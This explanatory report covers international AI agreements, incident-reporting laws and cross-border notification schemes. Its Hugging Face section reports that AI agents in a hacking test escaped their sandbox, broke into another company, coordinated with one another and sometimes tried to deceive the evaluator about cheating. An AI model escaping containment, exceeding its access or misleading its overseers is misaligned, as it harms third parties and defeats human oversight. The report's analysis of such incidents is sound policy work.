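# International agreements on AI: incident reporting, shared evaluations and pauses

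## What a binding agreement on AI is, and what exists today

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept common rules for how they and their companies build and use AI systems. Governments have so far produced mostly declarations, forums and voluntary reporting schemes. Some politicians want more. Members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

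A stricter agreement could place three central duties on states: to report serious AI incidents to one another, to test AI models by shared methods, and to pause development and deployment, or proceed in stages, when agreed indicators of risk rise. No agreement in force in December 2026 contains all three duties.

AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) rather than on rules written by a programmer. To train a model, a developer runs it on very large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Deployment is the release of the trained model to users, who may be the company's own staff, selected customers or the public. Both stages use compute, the computation that specialised chips carry out. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate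 is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, required roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, which makes the term difficult to use in a treaty.

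### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on treaties and is itself a treaty. A conference of states adopted it on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* has separate entries for conventions, charters, protocols, declarations and memoranda of understanding, but lawyers look at whether the states meant to bind themselves rather than at the name.

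Negotiators adopt a final text, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signature does not yet bind the state. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature "does not establish consent to be bound", according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Signature authenticates the text, allows the state to go on to ratify, and obliges it only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

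A state formally consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree before the president can ratify. The state then sends its instrument of ratification to the depositary, which a glossary from DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, describes as the custodian of the treaty. The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, once enough states have ratified it. Its final clauses set the number of ratifications required and any waiting period. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, an option covered in a chapter of a United Nations handbook on final clauses.

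A binding treaty does not by itself give anyone the power to compel a state to comply. Under the Vienna Convention, parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and if one of them commits a material breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty. If a state breaches a binding duty, the other parties therefore have a legal complaint and a lawful response, which is more than they would have if it broke a non-binding promise. Domestic courts and legislatures can also apply the duty where the national constitution allows it.

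States that agree on principles but not on details often start with a framework convention and add protocols later. SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment programme, describes an optional protocol as an instrument "of independent character and subject to independent ratification". Some parties to the main treaty can use it to take on further obligations, while the rest can stay out. The ozone treaties, for example, began with a framework convention in 1985 that contained general duties to cooperate and do research. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set limits on specific chemicals, with deadlines.

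The Montreal Protocol also provides a way to update numerical limits that become outdated. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the limits on chemicals already listed. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the depositary circulates it. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

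An AI treaty could divide its contents the same way. The main text would hold the duties, and a technical annex would hold the details that need regular updating: the training compute above which a model counts as frontier, the list of tests, and the scores that trigger a duty to act. A vote could then change the annex in months, while changing the main text might take years of ratifications. But a state that accepts an adjustable annex gives up some control over what it will owe later, and a government already nervous about its rivals may refuse for that reason.

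Reports on AI often confuse treaties with soft law and domestic law. Soft law consists of declarations, commitments and guidelines that states or companies adopt without legal obligation, so breaking them is embarrassing but not unlawful. Domestic law binds people and companies within one jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act is domestic law in this sense, although it applies in 27 countries. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that threshold without reopening the whole law, much as treaty parties could change an annex.

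Domestic instruments can be voluntary too. US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

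A treaty normally binds companies only through domestic law. If the United States ratified a treaty requiring it to report AI incidents, the federal government would be responsible for reporting. AI companies would not have to report under the treaty until Congress or an agency required them to.

### The Council of Europe convention

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all signed one treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. According to the Council's brochure on the convention, the organisation's members drafted the text with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members. China did not take part in the drafting.

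The convention is not in force. In *Framework Convention Marks Two Years (2026)*, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories and one party, the European Union, which ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only that ratification on 23 October 2026. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. If four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified on 24 October, it could have entered into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest.

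The United Kingdom signed on the opening day. Five weeks later, Lord Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords that the next step "will not happen overnight", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the day's debates, *Tuesday 15th October 2024* (2024). Two years on, the UK had still not ratified.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives several reasons why ratification has been slow. Ratification takes parliamentary votes, legal review and sometimes new legislation. Governments may also hesitate for political reasons. Once the convention enters into force, the Conference of the Parties would begin interpreting it and monitoring how states carry it out, and governments may not want that body to limit their choices while competitors remain free. The EU could move early because it already had the AI Act. The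 article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal, with states gaining the reputational benefit when they sign. The label fits the ratification record well. It would fit less well if a handful of small signatories ratified next year, since the threshold for entry into force is low and any three member states would meet its member-state requirement.

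The convention covers the effect of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If it entered into force, it would impose only weak forms of the three central duties (incident reporting, shared evaluations and pauses).

Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done to implement the convention, so a government could comply fully without mentioning an incident. Article 25 comes closer to requiring incident reports, because parties must exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI with significant effects on rights or democracy, including risks that arose in research. But they must do so only "as appropriate", and the article sets no deadline, does not list reportable events and does not say where to send reports.

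Article 16 obliges parties to require, "where appropriate", tests of AI systems before first use and after significant modification. Each state chooses its own tests, and the article gives governments no way to compare their results.

Article 16 also contains the provision closest to a pause. Each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause requires only this assessment, which each party makes for itself. It also covers only uses of AI. A government might ban emotion recognition in schools under the clause, for example, but no state is obliged to halt the training of a model because the model has become dangerous.

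The exclusions in Article 3 matter even more for frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, with three exceptions: the information exchange in Article 25, a call for supervised testing environments, and tests that could themselves interfere with rights. The convention therefore largely does not cover the training of frontier models, which is the stage most pause proposals target.

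The convention requires states to address the risks from private actors, but lets them either apply its principles and obligations to those actors directly or take "other appropriate measures". Lord Browne told the House of Lords in the same 2024 debate that the United States had insisted on this choice. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concluded that exemptions for most private-sector activity would probably limit the convention's effectiveness. That is a fair worry, though "exemption" is a strong word for letting states choose how to meet a duty. In the declarations so far, Norway and the EU have said they will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States, which has the largest AI companies, has made no declaration and could wait until ratification to do so.

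The convention's preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues, which leaves room for a stricter protocol on frontier models with its own scope and its own ratifying states. Amending the convention itself would be slow, because Article 28 requires every party to accept a change before it takes effect, and the text has no technical annex that a majority could update. Membership is another obstacle. China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot sign and would need an invitation after the convention enters into force. Article 31 requires the parties to consent unanimously to that invitation.

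### The UN bodies and the Hiroshima framework

The United Nations has a broader membership than the Council of Europe, but its AI bodies impose no duties of this kind. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, academics and civil society. Tanner and colleagues report that more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the session, and that governments were the only group to rank help with building national capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This difference matters for any later treaty because governments would have to ratify it. A second session is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, and the dialogue currently has no mandate to meet after that.

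The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the Geneva session. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the panel's evidence. States therefore have no obligations to the panel, and its findings create none for anyone. The panel could still help a future agreement by providing an account of the facts that negotiators from rival states might both accept.

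The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, works through companies. Under its code of conduct, developers of advanced AI should test for risks before and after release and work towards sharing incident reports. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, has run a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. In their answers, they describe their practices rather than report individual system failures. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues the leaders' texts at the Évian summit the following month did not mention the process.

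| Instrument | Report incidents | Test by shared methods | Pause | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Weak: exchange of risk information "as appropriate" | Weak: each state's own tests, "where appropriate" | Weak: each state assesses the need to halt certain uses | Not yet: a treaty, but not in force |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No: a forum |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No | No | No: an advisory body |
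| G7 Hiroshima framework | Voluntary: companies describe how they handle incidents | Voluntary: companies describe their own tests | No | No: soft law |

Other arrangements include a US–China channel for AI incidents, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and AI companies' Seoul commitments and White House accord. None of these is a treaty that states have ratified. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

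### An agreement that nobody wrote down

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. This raises the question of whether the agreement is a treaty.

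An unwritten agreement between heads of state is not a treaty in the sense of the Vienna Convention, which covers only written agreements. But Article 3 expressly leaves open the legal force of agreements outside the Convention's scope, including unwritten ones. Under Article 7, heads of state need no special document to conclude a treaty, because their office gives them the authority.

An international court has also held a state to a spoken statement. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to all of Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1933 that this reply bound Norway, because a foreign minister had given it on his government's behalf, to another state's envoy, on a matter within his responsibility.

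In the Greenland case, the judges knew what Ihlen had promised because he had recorded his own words in a minute. But the public has only one side's account of the Shenzhen understanding, and the official who gave it, Bessent, described it on television in two different ways. He spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions", and in another sentence said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the broad version and comply with the narrow one.

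Even the narrow version does not define involvement, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds is arguably involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the decisions reserved for humans are clearly defined.

There is also little sign that the two presidents meant to create a legal duty. At the APEC summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. They most likely reached a political understanding that would have almost no value in court.

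In practice it may be worth somewhat more, because a diplomat can invoke it and a general who wants to keep people in the chain of command can cite it. There is a precedent for such modest use. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not binding either, but at least the White House published what it covered in its account of the meeting.

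The Shenzhen understanding would be strengthened most by internal orders in each military. Tanner and colleagues note that a US memorandum of 5 June 2026 had already required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A rule on human involvement would fit in that directive. Nothing Bessent described would provide a comparable check on Chinese practice. The understanding also does not require either side to report, test or pause.

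The two governments could turn it into a treaty simply by exchanging short letters with the same wording (an "exchange of notes"), as long as both intend the letters to be binding. They would first have to choose between the wordings "any military decisions" and "no major military operation".

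## What counts as a reportable AI incident

The Council of Europe convention has no list of reportable events. A stricter treaty would need one, because governments can hold one another to a reporting duty only if they agree on which events it covers. Several organisations and legislatures have already written definitions, but they disagree most over whether an event must have caused harm to count.

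The OECD's definitions are the usual reference point. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) adopts the OECD's threshold for a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

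A near miss is narrower than a hazard because something has already gone wrong, and only luck or a working safeguard prevented serious harm. A model that can explain how to make a poison is a hazard for as long as people can use it. A near miss occurs if the model gives a would-be poisoner the recipe and the police arrest him before he acts.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can adapt the criteria to their own laws, but the framework does not require anyone to use them. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident in almost the same words as the OECD, so Chinese and Western negotiators would start from similar language, at least for harm that has already happened.

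### Reporting laws in the European Union and the United States

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an event that leads directly or indirectly to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

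Two articles of the Act require reports of incidents that meet this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of these systems must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious ones. A company that only uses such a system must tell the provider immediately, which the European Commission (2025) interprets in its draft guidance as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the same guidance, the Commission aims to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible.

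Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category that includes frontier models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act does not set a deadline in days.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as voluntary guidance that helps providers demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in an incident, depending on the harm. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 3(49) of the Act does not name.

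California's *SB 53*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer, under certain conditions that matter for the Hugging Face case below.

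New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

| Instrument | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Addressee |
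|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities; the AI Office for some providers |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
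| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
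| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | New York State, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation*, a study of the agents' behaviour by METR, a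 non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August gives the dates. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarms led to an investigation on 19 July. The company found that it was the source and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public the next day. A deadline that runs from when the developer becomes aware would therefore have started on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

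This was an incident by the OECD's definition, since agents entered another company's systems and copied private code. It is harder to say whether it was a serious incident, because nobody was injured and the known damage was limited.

California's emergency office concluded that the breach did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The breach clearly did not fit the three harm-based forms of critical safety incident. The fourth form applies only when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

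According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the evaluation clause is decisive because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the clause's wording better. They point out that OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. But they doubted that the other conditions were met, partly because there was no public evidence at the time that the agents had tried to hide what they did.

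In its August report, published 16 days after Snow spoke, OpenAI wrote that its models had sometimes tried to trick the evaluator into thinking they had not cheated. That strengthens the case for deception. The risk condition remains the hardest to meet, though OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". If California had decided that the definition fitted, an incident report would have been due by 4 August. It could have been very short, with only the four required items reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved.

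The EU had the stronger claim to a report. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and a cyberattack on another company fits naturally under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. On that reading, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 July.

Article 55 may not require a report of this breach, because the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype. The article applies only to models on the EU market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI (2026) described only the prototype as pre-release when it announced the breach. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, its role may be enough to trigger the reporting duty.

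Lawyers disagree about whether the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was, although future breaches may not be. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that some experts think the Act does not cover tests before a model's release, but a Commission official thinks it can when a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The Commission had found no violation by October.

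In practice the Commission heard about the breach informally. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials who said that OpenAI, and Anthropic in a similar case, had told them before the incidents became public. The Commission could not yet have punished the companies for failing to report, because its enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August.

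No US state law in force clearly required a report. New York's law would have set a deadline of 23 July had it been in force, but its definition of an incident has the same gaps as California's. Whether EU law required a report is still disputed, though Article 73 of the AI Act did not apply because it covers finished high-risk systems.

The events before the breach matter at least as much for a reporting treaty. Agents in other OpenAI runs had found an unauthorised route to the internet by 26 May, and a team at the company noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline and fixed what it had found. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents began the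 next escape a day later.

None of the laws in the table would have required anyone to report these near misses to a government. OpenAI is the public's only source on them, because it asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine just the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

Other developers would have benefited from an early warning. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. The intrusions had gone unnoticed until that review, which OpenAI's accident apparently prompted.

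Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures, whether or not anyone was harmed. Their main argument is that legislators are wrong to require proof that an event involved deception or raised catastrophic risk before a report is due, because a government usually needs the details in the report to judge this.

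Surprises are common in AI research, so reporting them all could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena answer that most reports could be brief, periodic or anonymised, with a fuller account once the developer has dealt with the problem. That would work for a national regulator with staff to read them, but governments exchanging reports would want a way to filter them.

### Eight criteria tested on ten incidents

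Such a filter is what Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out to build. They drew on existing AI laws and on reporting rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and arrived at eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, for example for military systems, take it out of scope?
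3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
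7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", the highest outcome, even if no harm has followed. So does one that causes severe harm across borders. An incident that reveals a wider risk but doesn't warrant escalation becomes an "alert", which calls for governments to share information or offer help. The assessor discards the rest.

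Gomez and colleagues then went through ten incidents on paper. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage against several countries' infrastructure | Escalate |
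| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of people without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database of email addresses and access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users across several providers suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot; AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
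| Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard (out of scope) |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard (AI not a cause) |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events where AI's role was easy to identify. The harder cases exposed four faults that Gomez and colleagues also find in the EU AI Act and SB 53.

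Both laws mostly require a report only after harm is confirmed. But a developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied its weights, without learning what happened next. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. The International Health Regulations already require such early reports for a few diseases, but in California only the deception clause requires a report before harm occurs.

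The laws also judge each incident separately. Grok's users produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak, and an assessor might give any one of them a severity of 2 or 3. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, avoids this problem by requiring a firm to add together computer failures that share a root cause and report on the total.

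Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test. An engineer cannot tell from a server log whether a model has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are precise but so high that they miss many incidents. A hack that psychologically harmed 10,000 people would reach neither. DORA uses several moderate thresholds instead, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, an outage of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000.

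The last fault concerns continuous harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Depending on whether this counts as an incident, developers would have to report it constantly or not at all. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from finance, where firms compare their fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would likewise report an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. Regulators would first have to agree on categories, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would then have to collect data continuously to establish what is normal.

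The four faults are visible in the texts of the laws, so they do not depend on the test. The test is weaker evidence. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and decided the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The two Russian cases overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. All ten incidents were notable enough to attract attention, so the test cannot show how many trivial events the criteria would let through.

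Two of the escalations also depend more on judgement than on the published scale. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The assessors put both at level 4 only when they considered the incidents in aggregate, and the scale has no rule for combining level 3 scores across categories. A government that wanted to avoid reporting could apply the same criteria and rate both at level 3.

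The Hugging Face breach, which happened after the paper's cut-off of April 2026, would escalate at the third criterion because OpenAI lost control of its agents. That is a better result than California's law produced. But escalation would still have depended on OpenAI noticing the breach, and Hugging Face noticed it first. Gomez and colleagues call this problem detection asymmetry, meaning that developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them. A treaty that let states wait for a developer's report would have the same problem. One remedy is to let victims and outside researchers report too, as California already does for members of the public.

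### How rare reporting duties are

A government can share information only about the incidents it learns of, and most governments have no right to be told about them. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in the European Union and 19 countries and territories that are influential in AI governance but host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious-incident reporting. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. France and Germany rely entirely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no duty at all.

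To be enforceable, a reporting duty must specify who has to report, what triggers a report, the deadline and the penalty for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions have both a deadline and a penalty. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. Nineteen provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU on companies that build general-purpose models. Their study excluded the United States and China, so the count leaves out SB 53.

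Some countries use existing reporting channels for AI incidents. Under South Korea's voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, firms should report AI incidents to the financial supervisor. Two Indian guidelines use the national cybersecurity agency's six-hour reporting deadline. This approach is quick to set up, but a channel designed for data breaches may miss AI failures that don't leak personal data.

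No jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses. The Korean guidelines come closest, since they cover incidents that may still occur. The EU's Code defines a near miss but lets the provider decide whether it is important enough to report. Schwab and colleagues read the instruments in full, but they designed their mapping around duties triggered by serious harm, so they could have missed a near-miss rule. Similarly, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's report have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

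India's planned national database of AI incidents separates reporting from punishment to encourage companies to come forward. A treaty could do the same for near misses, where governments depend most on developers being honest, and keep penalties for concealing serious harm.

Every reporting duty in the sample also covers only what a single company or public body can see of its own systems. If three developers each saw a system escape its test environment once, each might reasonably dismiss it as a fluke, and no institution in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for comparing the three reports.

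## How governments would notify one another of an incident

A regulator that compared such reports would still know only what companies in its own country had told it. An AI agent can run on servers in one country and enter computers in another, so one government may have information that another needs. A treaty would therefore have to provide for the developer to tell a national contact point, which would tell foreign governments or an international body. Experts would then help contain the problem, and someone would inform the public.

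No AI treaty in force sets up a system for governments to notify one another of an incident. States have built comparable arrangements for nuclear accidents, epidemics, air crashes and dangerous encounters between rival militaries.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own, then traced the material to the Soviet Union and asked its government about it. Soviet media carried a brief statement that evening.

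Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". The first message need only give the accident's nature, time and location. Details such as the probable cause, the weather and radiation measurements follow as they become available. The IAEA relays the notification to its member states, and every party names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. A government can supply information in confidence, which limits how others may use it. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but have no duty to.

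Under a companion treaty on assistance, a state can ask the IAEA or other governments for experts and equipment, and those governments must promptly say whether they can provide them. The state that asked keeps overall control of the work on its territory.

States now report accidents more readily than the Soviet Union reported Chernobyl in 1986, but the convention has not made them share information freely. Japan was in contact with the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, yet the agency's director general flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no state reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The convention lets the state where an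 accident happens judge whether it must notify others, although that state has the most reason to hide it. Because the doses in Europe were harmless, the state responsible for the ruthenium could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone.

### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every state to report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Officials use a decision tree, in Annex 2, to decide what to report. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For other events, officials ask four questions:

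1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The regulations also expect national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a state that meets both deadlines takes at most three days to notify the WHO.

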